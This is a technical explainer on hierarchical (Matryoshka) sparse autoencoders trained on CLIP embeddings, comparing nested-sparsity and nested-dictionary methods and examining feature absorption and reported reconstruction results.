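# Hierarchical sparse autoencoders applied to CLIP and other vision models

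## CLIP embeddings, sparse autoencoders and the idea of a concept hierarchy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an internal vector of a larger network as a short weighted sum of learned directions. Researchers hope that many of these directions stand for something a person can name, such as "smile" or "bird". Hierarchical SAEs, most of which are called Matryoshka SAEs after the nested Russian dolls, are also meant to give a rough version of the vector with a few directions and fill in the detail with more. Researchers developed most of these methods on language models and have since applied them to vision models, especially CLIP, which is a component of many image search engines, image generators and multimodal chatbots.

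### Images and texts in one space

OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. The training task was to work out which text in a batch belonged to which image. They switched to this task because it was easier than their first one, predicting the exact words that go with an image, which the network learned slowly.

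The batches held 32,768 pairs. For a batch of $N$ pairs, a linear map takes the output of each encoder to a vector of the same length, and the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, $N \times N$ values in all. Training pushes up the $N$ similarities of true pairs and pushes down the $N^2 - N$ others. Write $a_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. The probability that the model gives to the right text for image $i$ is

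$$P_i = \frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}$$

and the loss is the average of $-\log P_i$, averaged again with the same quantity computed from texts to images. The number $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the model must choose. At a low temperature, a small lead in similarity turns into near certainty. CLIP adjusts $\tau$ during training, from 0.07 at the start to about 0.01.

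Images and texts share an embedding space because CLIP's training loss compares them there. This lets a sentence serve as a classifier. For example, the images whose embeddings lie closest to the embedding of "a photo of a dog" should show dogs.

However, CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two completely separate regions of the space, a *modality gap* first described in *Mind the Gap* (2022). The loss allows this gap because subtracting the same amount from every $a_{ij}$ in the formula above leaves $P_i$ unchanged. The right text only has to be closer to the image than the wrong texts are, even if all of them are far away.

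Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* attributed it partly to initialization, since two encoders with random weights already send their outputs into separate narrow cones. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an experiment in which the gap still appears after this and the other proposed causes are removed. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) ran the cleanest test, using only images, in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and differently distorted views of the same handwritten digits, so the embeddings overlapped at the outset. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets separated almost at once. In their analysis, the effect occurs only at low temperatures, and CLIP's temperature ends up in that range. The gap makes it harder to name the directions in a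 dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns from images, because the embeddings of words that might describe them lie in a different region of the space.

Two other encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, recur in this literature. SigLIP, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), keeps CLIP's pair of encoders but is trained to classify each image–text pair separately as matching or not. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), it still has a modality gap. DINOv2, introduced in *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), was trained on a large curated collection of images alone. It has no text encoder, so there are no word vectors to compare its embeddings with.

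The choice of encoder vector also matters. A vision transformer, the usual image encoder in these studies, divides the picture into square patches and carries one vector per patch through its layers, along with an extra vector called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. The linear map turns the final state of the class token into the *pooled embedding*, a single vector for the whole image. This vector has 768 numbers in ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP model that most of these studies use, and 512 in the smaller ViT-B/16. For text, CLIP uses the state at the end-of-sequence marker. The patch vectors matter because multimodal language models such as LLaVA take them as input instead of the pooled embedding. Features of the pooled embedding can indicate that an image contains a bird, and features of the patch vectors can also indicate where it is.

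### The flat sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in an embedding mostly can't be interpreted on their own. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a single CLIP neuron that responds to cellphones, rulers and many other objects. The common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An SAE tries to undo the overlap by using many more directions than there are dimensions, with only a few active at a time.

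In the form that Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, apply to pooled CLIP embeddings, an encoder turns the embedding $x$ into a list of activations $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

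Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the embedding space. The columns together make up the dictionary. The vectors $b$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets many activations to zero. The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the dimension of the embedding, so 6,144 features for a 768-dimensional embedding give a factor of 8. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. With eight times as many directions as dimensions, an SAE could easily do this without learning informative features, so training must also force most activations to zero. A *flat* SAE does this with a single reconstruction target, using one of three common rules.

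The oldest rule uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$, to the loss. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that gradient descent can't use this count because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The L1 penalty has a usable derivative, but it also causes activation shrinkage. For a single feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength $s$ in the input, minimising $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = s - \lambda/2$. The autoencoder therefore understates every active feature by the same amount, and sets a feature to zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$.

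TopK replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed rule that keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) showed on language models that this avoids shrinkage, lets the researcher set the sparsity directly and reconstructs better than the L1 version at equal sparsity. The drawback is that $k$ is the same for every input, so a photograph of an empty sky gets as many features as one of a crowded market.

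BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between inputs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so each input uses $k$ features on average. In their test on a language model, some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80. A drawback is that, during training, the features an input may use depend on the other inputs in its batch. After training, Bussmann et al. replace this rule with one fixed threshold for all inputs, estimated from the smallest activations kept in a number of batches. They found lower reconstruction error than with TopK on both language models they tried, but they did not check whether people could interpret the features any better.

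Four measures come up in nearly every comparison. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) divides the reconstruction error by the spread of the embeddings around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and an autoencoder that always returned the average embedding would have an FVU of 1. *Cosine similarity* compares only the directions of $x$ and $\hat{x}$. This suits CLIP because its users normally scale embeddings to length 1, and Zaigrajew and colleagues add that SAEs struggle mostly with reconstructing length. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an FVU of 0.11 and a cosine similarity of 0.94 on CLIP for a TopK SAE with 6,144 features, 64 of them active per image.

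*Active features per input* is the number of non-zero activations. Most papers write it $L_0$, but Zaigrajew and colleagues use $L_0$ for the share of zeros, which is easy to misread. Even when 80 per cent of activations are zero, a dictionary of 6,144 features still has about 1,200 active on each image. *Dead features* never or almost never activate, so they waste capacity. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent in an autoencoder of 16 million features by using a suitable initialisation and an extra loss term that gives dead features something to reconstruct.

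Good values on all four measures would still not show that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could assign every possible input its own direction and reconstruct it perfectly with one active feature, yet contain no structure. The features may also reflect the training run rather than the model. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than half of its features reappear, although broader groups of related features are more stable.

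### When the general feature goes missing

Sparsity can also cause *feature splitting*, which is the main reason researchers wanted hierarchical SAEs. If a small dictionary has a feature for "bird", a larger one may replace it with "rooster", "owl" and "gull". Each new feature may be clear, but the dictionary no longer has one for birds in general. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how larger dictionaries cover more concepts but lose more of the general ones.

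*Feature absorption*, a term from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), is harder to notice. Here the "bird" feature remains and fires on owls and gulls, but it does not fire when "rooster" does. Anyone who looked at the images that activate it most would see only birds and would call it a bird detector, even though it misses every rooster. This is *hard* absorption. In a softer kind, the general feature only weakens.

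Training for sparsity favours a "rooster" feature that includes the bird direction, because the "bird" feature can then stay off. Suppose the embedding of a rooster photograph is $b + r$, where $b$ is the direction for birds, $r$ is whatever sets roosters apart, and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary with the directions $b$ and $r$ needs two active features, each at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If we replace $r$ with $b + r$, scaled to length 1, one feature at strength $\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the embedding exactly, and the penalty falls to about 1.41 as long as the "bird" feature stays off. Under TopK, the replacement frees a slot for another feature. The "rooster" feature can always include the bird direction because every rooster is a bird.

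Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with artificial data built from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one could occur only alongside another, the general feature failed to fire in the presence of the specific one, and the specific feature's direction became the sum of the two. In an SAE trained on a real language model, a feature for words that start with S failed on "short" because a feature for that word had taken over the information about its first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. The same argument applies to images, because it requires only a sparsity rule and concepts that imply one another, and images contain many such concepts.

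### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

Papers on this subject use the word "hierarchical" for three different things.

Zaigrajew and colleagues treat hierarchy mainly as coarse-to-fine reconstruction. If an embedding is rebuilt from its few strongest features and then from progressively more of them, the error should keep falling. One can test this without knowing what any feature means.

In the 2025 paper by Bussmann and colleagues, the concept hierarchy is an ordering of the dictionary. Earlier features should be general ("punctuation mark") and later ones specific ("comma"). The ordering concerns what the features mean, but it does not identify which general feature each specific one belongs under.

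Grandien and colleagues aim to organize features into a graph, with an arrow from a parent feature to a child feature when the child represents a more specific case of the parent's concept. The parent should be active whenever the child is, and a feature may have several parents. One of their graphs, from an SAE trained on CLIP, runs from birds to chickens, then to roosters, hens and eggs.

The first property does not guarantee the other two. Zaigrajew and colleagues write that the strongest few features capture high-level concepts, but the loss does not require this. If "rooster" accounts for more of an embedding than "bird" does, the coarse version of that image will consist of "rooster", and "bird" will be added later or not at all. Principal component analysis, the classical way to compress a set of vectors, also reconstructs from coarse to fine, but nobody expects its components to form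 a taxonomy.

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on the same CLIP embeddings, and their results show that an SAE can be hierarchical in one of the three senses without being hierarchical in the others. The Matching-Pursuit SAE works strictly from coarse to fine, picking a feature at each step to explain what the previous steps left over. It had the lowest error of the six, with an FVU of 0.06 against 0.11 to 0.14 for the others. Its parent-child graph was empty, partly because the graphing method required the parent to be active in about 90 per cent of the cases where the child was, and this SAE discourages similar features from firing together. A different graphing method did find parents and children in it, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents. The plain TopK SAE, which has no nesting, produced a graph that included 2,120 of its 6,144 features,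 and the children in it mostly were more specific. An SAE with a tree built into its architecture, with 361 parents and 16 children each, did no better on specificity than the Matching-Pursuit SAE.

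## Two ways to nest a sparse autoencoder

Two training methods are called Matryoshka SAE, and researchers have used both on CLIP. The first, nested sparsity, reconstructs each embedding from its few strongest features, then from more and more of them. The second, nested dictionaries, uses a fixed list of features and reconstructs the embedding from the first few, then from more and more of the list, always starting at the top.

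The shared name comes from Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 technique that trains an embedding so that its first few numbers already work as a smaller embedding. Noa Nabeshima applied the idea to SAEs in December 2024, in a post titled *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. About a week later, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published a very similar method, which they had developed and named independently. The two efforts merged in the 2025 paper by Bussmann and colleagues. Zaigrajew and colleagues introduced nested sparsity in February 2025 and also called their method a Matryoshka SAE, or MSAE. Both 2025 papers appeared at ICML.

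A statement like "Matryoshka SAEs do well on CLIP" could refer to either method. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports high monosemanticity scores for nested dictionaries, while Zaigrajew and colleagues report very accurate reconstructions for nested sparsity. Neither result is much evidence about how the other method performs.

### Nested sparsity

Zaigrajew and colleagues train one autoencoder at many sparsity levels at once, to avoid the drawbacks of the L1 penalty and of a fixed $k$.

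The encoder first computes the activations $z$ of all features with a ReLU. The training program then goes through a list of increasing numbers $k_1 < k_2 < \dots < k_n$. For each one it keeps the $k_i$ largest activations of that image, sets the others to zero, and decodes what is left. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \,\big\| x - \big(W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}_{k_i}(z) + b_{\text{pre}}\big) \big\|^2$$

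All levels share one encoder and one dictionary. For a dictionary of 6,144 features, the list runs from 64 to 6,144.

A feature's influence on the loss therefore depends on its rank within the image. The 64 strongest features are used in every reconstruction, so an error in any of them counts $n$ times. The 5,000th-ranked feature is used only in reconstructions that keep at least 5,000 features. The same feature can be among the 64 strongest on one image and rank 5,000th on the next.

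At the last level, $k = 6{,}144$, so TopK removes nothing and the reconstruction is that of a plain ReLU autoencoder without the usual L1 penalty. Nothing at this level discourages using more features, so the pressure towards a compact description comes entirely from the smaller values of $k$. The last level does give weak features a training signal. Under a flat TopK rule, a feature that never reaches the top $k$ gets no signal from the reconstruction error, which is one way that features die.

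The weights $\alpha_i$ set the balance between the levels. Uniform weighting (UW) gives every level a weight of 1. Reverse weighting (RW) gives the sparsest reconstruction a weight of $n$, falling to 1 for the last. This favours good reconstructions from few features but makes the reconstruction from all of them somewhat worse. Putting all the weight on the first level would give an ordinary TopK SAE with $k = 64$, while putting it all on the last would give an autoencoder whose only sparsity rule is the ReLU.

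After training, the user can remove TopK and keep every positive activation, or choose a $k$ that suits the purpose, perhaps 64 for a description short enough to read and several hundred for a more accurate reconstruction. The user can also vary $k$ in a flat SAE, but it was trained for only one value.

Soft-capping is an optional addition that limits how large an activation can become. A ReLU has no upper bound, and without an L1 penalty the loss does nothing to discourage a very large activation that happens to reduce the error. The usual form of soft-capping replaces $z$ with

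$$c \tanh(z/c)$$

where $c$ is the cap. With $c = 10$, an activation of 1 stays at about 1, while an activation of 30 shrinks to 9.95. The function always increases with $z$, so it leaves the ranking of a given set of activations as it was, and TopK would select the same features. The drawback is that differences between very strong activations almost disappear: 30 and 40 end up within 0.05 of each other.

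### Nested dictionaries

In the other method, the dictionary has a fixed order. The training program picks a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths, and for each length $m$ it reconstructs the embedding from the first $m$ features alone. In the form that Bussmann and colleagues use, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - \big(W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{1:m} + b_{\text{dec}}\big) \big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

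Here $z_{1:m}$ is the list of activations with everything after position $m$ set to zero, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is Gao and colleagues' extra term for dead features. On every image, feature 10 contributes to every prefix that includes it, however weak its activation. The last feature contributes only to the full reconstruction.

A separate rule still has to make the activations sparse. Bussmann and colleagues apply BatchTopK once, to the whole dictionary, before they divide it into prefixes. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on its strength, while its position only affects which reconstructions it can help with. Active features concentrate early in the list, even though no rule places them there, because a feature used in five reconstructions is more useful than one used in a single reconstruction. In a dictionary of 36,864 features with 32 active per input on average,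 the first 2,304 accounted for 22 of the 32.

This design is meant to remove the incentive for absorption. Suppose that, for the rooster photograph with bird direction $b$ and remainder $r$, the "bird" feature belongs to the first prefix and the "rooster" feature comes later. If "rooster" has absorbed the bird direction and "bird" stays off, the first prefix reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If "bird" fires, the error is 1. The loss therefore favours a "bird" feature that also fires on roosters, and the "rooster" feature then only needs to add $r$.

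Under nested sparsity, the same calculation favors absorption. With one feature allowed, separate "bird" and "rooster" features leave an error of 1, while a "rooster" feature that includes the bird direction leaves 0. With two features allowed, both solutions leave 0. The actual list of sparsity levels starts at 64 instead of 1, which weakens the incentive to absorb, but absorption still frees a slot for another feature, as it does in a flat TopK SAE. Nothing in the nested-sparsity objective discourages absorption, and reverse weighting should strengthen the incentive.

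Bussmann and colleagues tested their mechanism on artificial data similar to that of Chanin and colleagues. The flat SAE again showed absorption, but in the nested SAE the parent feature kept firing alongside its children. They then trained SAEs on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and measured absorption with the first-letter test. At 40 active features per input, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested SAE and 0.49 for a flat BatchTopK SAE.

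### Choosing the prefixes

Nabeshima drew the prefix lengths at random. Each batch used ten prefixes. One was always the whole dictionary, which ensured that the last features got enough training. The other nine lengths came from a truncated Pareto distribution, which yields many short prefixes and few long ones.

Random lengths allow a fine-grained order because a cut can fall between any two features, but a cut rarely falls between two particular neighbours. Nabeshima suspected that absorption can therefore still occur when a parent and its child are adjacent in the list and the child appears about as often as the parent does without it.

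The original version also re-sorted the dictionary at every batch, moving features forward if they had large squared activations, weighted by the length of their directions. Nabeshima later withdrew the claim that this helped. Without re-sorting, reconstruction at equal sparsity was slightly better and the autoencoder solved the artificial problem about as often, so the loss alone seems to be enough to produce an order.

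For their main experiments, Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The first four groups successively double in size, and the last contains the remaining features. Random prefixes had done about as well in their tests, though slightly worse on two measures, and they can complicate training on several GPUs. Training with five prefixes took about 50 per cent longer than training a flat SAE.

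They also varied the number of groups. Three groups preserved more of the language model's performance than five, but allowed more absorption. Ten groups reduced absorption slightly further, but the model performed significantly worse and the features became harder to explain automatically. They concluded that the exact number isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise.

Their standard loss weights every prefix equally, but they also tried weighting each prefix by the number of new features it adds. For prefixes of 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the dictionary, this changes the weights from a third each to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The language model then performed about as well as with a flat SAE, but absorption increased. This is expected, because putting all the weight on the full dictionary would give a flat BatchTopK SAE. Reverse weighting in the nested-sparsity method instead puts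 more weight on the coarse levels.

Normally, an error in the full reconstruction also adjusts the features in the first group, because the larger reconstructions build on the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues also tried blocking this, so that each group learned only from the error at its own level. Absorption fell when few features were active, but the SAE did worse at preserving the model's performance and at two tests of whether its features isolate useful concepts, and they dropped the idea. In the version they kept, the first group is therefore a compromise between reconstructing the input on its own and providing a good base for the later groups.

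*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* applies nested dictionaries to CLIP with four prefixes, which cover 6.25, 18.75, 43.75 and 100 per cent of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 6,144 features, the prefixes contain 384, 1,152, 2,688 and 6,144 features. BatchTopK activates an average of 20 features per image. At test time, a separate threshold for each feature replaces BatchTopK, and the average on the pooled embedding is then about 20 to 22.5, depending on the size of the dictionary. A nested-sparsity SAE without TopK has about 1,200 active features, so the published figures for the two methods are for very different levels of sparsity.

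Another experiment in the same paper used iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, with prefixes of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features. The researchers matched these sizes to the number of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the iNaturalist taxonomy. But the prefixes are cumulative, so if the first three features stood for the three kingdoms, only 13 of the first 16 would be left for the 16 phyla.

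### A worked example

A small example shows what each method puts in order. Suppose there are four concepts, "animal", "dog", "cat" and "grass", whose directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. There are two images:

- image 1 is 3 animal + 4 dog + 1 grass
- image 2 is 3 animal + 4 cat + 1 grass

Assume that the dictionary already contains exactly these four directions, and leave out the learned offset. (With only two images, the offset could take over everything they share, including "animal". A real training set has plenty of pictures without animals.)

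Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared error is the sum of the squared values of the missing features. Under nested sparsity with $k = 1$, image 1 keeps "dog", its strongest feature. "Animal" and "grass" are missing, so the error is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. Image 2 keeps "cat", also with an error of 10. With $k = 2$, both images add "animal" and the error falls to 1, and with $k = 3$, they add "grass" and it falls to 0.

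This works as a coarse-to-fine reconstruction, but the specific concept comes before the general one. The order also differs between the two images (dog, animal, grass for one and cat, animal, grass for the other), and nothing in the trained autoencoder marks "animal" as the more general feature.

With nested dictionaries, a prefix of one feature must hold the same feature for both images. The squared errors for each candidate are:

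| First feature | Image 1 | Image 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| dog | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| cat | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| grass | 25 | 25 | 50 |

"Animal" leaves more error than "dog" on image 1, but "dog" doesn't help with image 2, where the error stays at the full 26. "Animal" therefore comes first, with a total error of 34 compared with 36 for "dog". A prefix of two would hold "animal" and either "dog" or "cat", with a total error of 18, compared with 20 for "dog" and "cat" together.

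The margin is narrow, and small changes reverse the order. If the strength of "dog" and "cat" rose from 4 to 4.5, "dog" would leave a total error of 40.25, against 42.5 for "animal". Adding a second, identical dog photograph at the original strengths would also put "dog" first, merely because the collection would have more dogs in it. "Dog" would then remove 32 from the total error and "animal" 27. The order depends, at least for perpendicular directions, on the sum of each feature's squared activations over the whole data set. A general feature is active on more images, which helps raise its total, but a specific feature can make up for this by being strong. "Grass" is in both original pictures, just like "animal", but comes last because it is weak.

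A reader raised the same point in the comments on Nabeshima's post. A parent that occurs 30 per cent of the time with strength 2 contributes $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$ to the expected error, and a child that occurs 15 per cent of the time with strength 10 contributes $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$. The autoencoder would probably learn the child first and merge the parent into it, which is another case of absorption. The reader added that real language models might never contain such pairs.

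Nested sparsity ranks features separately for each image by how strongly they activate, and doesn't label any as general. Nested dictionaries use one ranking for all images, based on how much the features explain across the data, which is related to generality but not the same. With fixed prefixes, the ranking only orders groups of features. The loss treats all 384 features in the first CLIP group alike, so feature 1 need not be more general than feature 384.

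### When the first feature is a blend

The example assumed that the dictionary contained the right four directions. A real SAE has to learn its directions, and training tends to favor different ones for a short prefix. If the single feature in the first prefix can point anywhere, the best choice for the two images is the direction of their average, 3 animal + 2 dog + 2 cat + 1 grass. This leaves an error of 8 on each image, or 16 in total, which is less than half of what the pure "animal" direction leaves. The first feature still fires on both animals, but its direction now has large dog and cat components.

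The later features then have to correct for this. Subtracting the blend from image 1 leaves 2 dog − 2 cat, and subtracting it from image 2 leaves 2 cat − 2 dog. The ideal "dog" feature therefore points towards dog and away from cat.

The same pattern shows up in trained autoencoders. A commenter on Nabeshima's post trained a nested dictionary on artificial data with one parent and two children, using prefixes of one and three features. The parent feature included weaker versions of both children, and each child feature had a negative component of the other. An ordinary SAE with a single feature learned the same blend, so nesting didn't cause it. The commenter concluded that the method rests on the mistaken assumption that a small dictionary will learn clean general concepts if specific ones aren't available. Nabeshima had already found that using every possible prefix in every batch didn't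 remove the mixing.

Nabeshima and the reader disagreed somewhat about whether this blend is a fault. Nabeshima thought it might be reasonable, because if most animals in the data are dogs or cats, a feature for "one of these clusters is present" should lean towards dogs and cats. The reader replied that an SAE which can't recover known directions from simple artificial data is hard to trust on a real model. The concepts in this test occurred more often than most concepts probably do in a language model, which may exaggerate the effect, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. In a nested dictionary trained on CLIP, an early feature may fire on all the right images while its direction carries some of the most common special cases. Adding that direction to an embedding might reveal the problem, which wouldn't be visible in the feature's top images.

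## Reconstruction and sparsity on CLIP embeddings

Zaigrajew and colleagues report that nested sparsity reconstructs CLIP embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.99 at about 80 per cent sparsity, which they describe as a new state of the art. The nested dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* leave between a fifth and a third of the variance unexplained. Much of the difference is probably because nested sparsity uses many more features per image.

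### The nested-sparsity experiments

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their SAEs on pooled image embeddings from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They tested them on ImageNet-1k, a standard image classification data set with 1,000 classes, and on captions from CC3M's validation set. They repeated this for ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 at expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32, so the dictionaries for ViT-L/14 have 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 features. Before training, they centred the embeddings of each modality separately. This removes the offset between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which is a large part of the modality gap and would otherwise make captions a very hard test for an SAE trained on images.

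With ViT-L/14 and 6,144 features, reverse weighting set 82.9 per cent of activations to zero on ImageNet and had an FVU of 0.007. Uniform weighting set 74.8 per cent to zero and had an FVU of 0.002. A flat TopK SAE with $k = 64$ set 95.0 per cent to zero but had a much higher FVU of 0.172. The table lists the approximate numbers of active features that these percentages imply, along with the results on captions.

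| SAE (6,144 features) | Active per image | FVU, images | Active per caption | FVU, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 490 | 0.185 | 610 | 0.427 |
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.003$ | 2,160 | 0.004 | 2,400 | 0.041 |
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 2,750 | 0.002 | 2,940 | 0.035 |
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 310 | 0.172 | 1,750 | 0.760 |
| TopK, $k = 128$ | 440 | 0.098 | 1,350 | 0.537 |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 610 | 0.011 | 1,330 | 0.366 |
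| Nested sparsity, reverse weighting | 1,050 | 0.007 | 1,080 | 0.060 |
| Nested sparsity, uniform weighting | 1,550 | 0.002 | 1,510 | 0.026 |

On images, uniform weighting clearly beats the two ReLU SAEs with weak penalties, since it uses far fewer features and its error is as low or lower. Neither reverse weighting nor the TopK SAE with $k = 256$ is better on both counts, because the TopK SAE has a slightly higher error but uses about 40 per cent fewer features. On ViT-B/16 with 8,192 features, the TopK SAE reached an FVU of 0.003 with about 530 active features, while reverse weighting reached 0.002 with about 1,140. The TopK SAE reached these values even though more than half of its dictionary was dead.

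To test whether the remaining errors matter in practice, Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the original ImageNet embeddings and then ran it on the reconstructions. Its prediction stayed the same for 99.5 per cent of images with uniform weighting, 98.7 per cent with reverse weighting, 98.7 per cent with TopK at $k = 256$ and 93.0 per cent with TopK at $k = 64$. An FVU of 0.172 therefore changes the prediction for only about one image in 14, and reducing the FVU from 0.011 to 0.007 makes no visible difference to this classifier.

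Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured neighbourhood alignment (CKNNA), which compares the similarity of images in the embedding space with their similarity in the space of feature activations. It counts a pair only if one image is among the other's ten nearest neighbours in both spaces, and higher scores are better. TopK with $k = 256$ had the highest score on ViT-L/14 images at this dictionary size, 0.874, although the researchers cite this measure as a strength of their own method. Their method scored 0.848 with uniform weighting and 0.809 with reverse weighting. On the smaller ViT-B/16, uniform weighting scored higher than that TopK setting, 0.814 to 0.787.

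### More active features than dimensions

With reverse weighting, the average image has more active features than the 768 dimensions of its ViT-L/14 embedding, which is strange for a sparse representation. By Carathéodory's theorem, any positively weighted sum of directions in 768 dimensions can be rewritten as a positively weighted sum of at most 768 of those directions. For an image with 1,050 active features, one could therefore discard at least 282 of them, adjust the weights of the others and get exactly the same reconstruction.

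In larger dictionaries, the share of zeros can also rise even when more features are active per image. Zaigrajew and colleagues write that only their method consistently improves in both sparsity and reconstruction as the dictionary grows. With reverse weighting, the share of zeros rises from 82.9 to 88.4 and then 92.7 per cent as the dictionary doubles twice, but the number of active features per image also rises, from about 1,050 to 1,430 and then 1,790. The FVU falls from 0.007 to 0.003, but the largest dictionary uses about 70 per cent more features per image than the smallest.

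A list of 1,000 features per image is too long for a person to read, and Zaigrajew and colleagues don't suggest reading all of it. They say the weakest activations help with reconstruction rather than carry meaning. However, the FVU of 0.007 applies to the full list. The error is higher with only the strongest features, which are the ones a person would read.

### The TopK baselines probably ran without TopK

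A TopK SAE with $k = 64$ can have at most 64 active features, yet the one in the table above has about 310 on images and 1,750 on captions. The number also varies widely from caption to caption, which a fixed $k$ would prevent. The most likely explanation is that the tests dropped TopK and kept every positive activation, as Zaigrajew and colleagues do with their own SAEs after training.

Testing without TopK would put the baselines at a serious disadvantage. While a TopK SAE is training, an activation ranked 65th or lower never reaches the decoder, so the reconstruction loss doesn't train the SAE to make that activation useful or to keep it at zero. If the test removes TopK, all these activations enter the reconstruction. There are about 250 of them on an average image and nearly 1,700 on an average caption, which would explain why the FVU on captions is as high as 0.76. The nested SAEs avoid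 this problem because their last training level already uses every positive activation.

Another study's result also suggests that the baselines could have done better. The TopK SAE of Grandien and colleagues, with the same dictionary size and 64 active features, had an FVU of 0.11 on CLIP, while this baseline had 0.172 with about 310 active features. Differences in training may explain some of the gap. But the table's caption results are poor evidence that TopK SAEs fail on text, because those results probably come from SAEs run in a mode they weren't trained for.

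Zaigrajew and colleagues avoided the problem in one experiment, where they trained nested SAEs with only two levels, $k = 128$ and $k = 256$, and compared them with a flat TopK SAE at each value. None of these SAEs had trained without TopK, so dropping it would handicap all of them. The nested SAEs roughly matched the better flat SAE on reconstruction and neighbourhood alignment, with sparsity similar to that of at least one of the two flat SAEs. Their advantage grew when the dictionary size doubled. This experiment is better evidence for nested sparsity than the headline comparison, although it shows a smaller benefit.

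The nested SAEs had far fewer dead features than the TopK SAEs. At 6,144 features, they had 4 with reverse weighting and 22 with uniform weighting, while the TopK SAEs had between 117 and 335. In the largest dictionary, with 24,576 features, the TopK SAE with $k = 64$ had 9,347 dead features and the nested SAEs had 142 and 162. This fits the idea that the last level keeps weak features in training. But these figures also need some care, because TopK SAEs normally depend on a method for reviving dead features, such as the extra loss term of Gao and colleagues. Zaigrajew and colleagues didn't use one.

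Dead features also occur with nested sparsity. With uniform weighting, 491 of 12,288 features (4 per cent) were dead. Soft-capping reduced this to 172, and from 124 to 66 with reverse weighting. It also made the activations slightly sparser, while FVU rose by only 0.001 to 0.002, or about 0.003 at 6,144 features.

### Adding features in order of strength

Zaigrajew and colleagues used a *progressive recovery* test to check whether their SAEs had learned a hierarchy. For each image, they sorted the active features by strength and rebuilt the embedding from the strongest few, then added more features in steps, measuring the FVU and neighbourhood alignment at each step. This test also compares the SAEs more fairly, because they all use the same number of features at each step.

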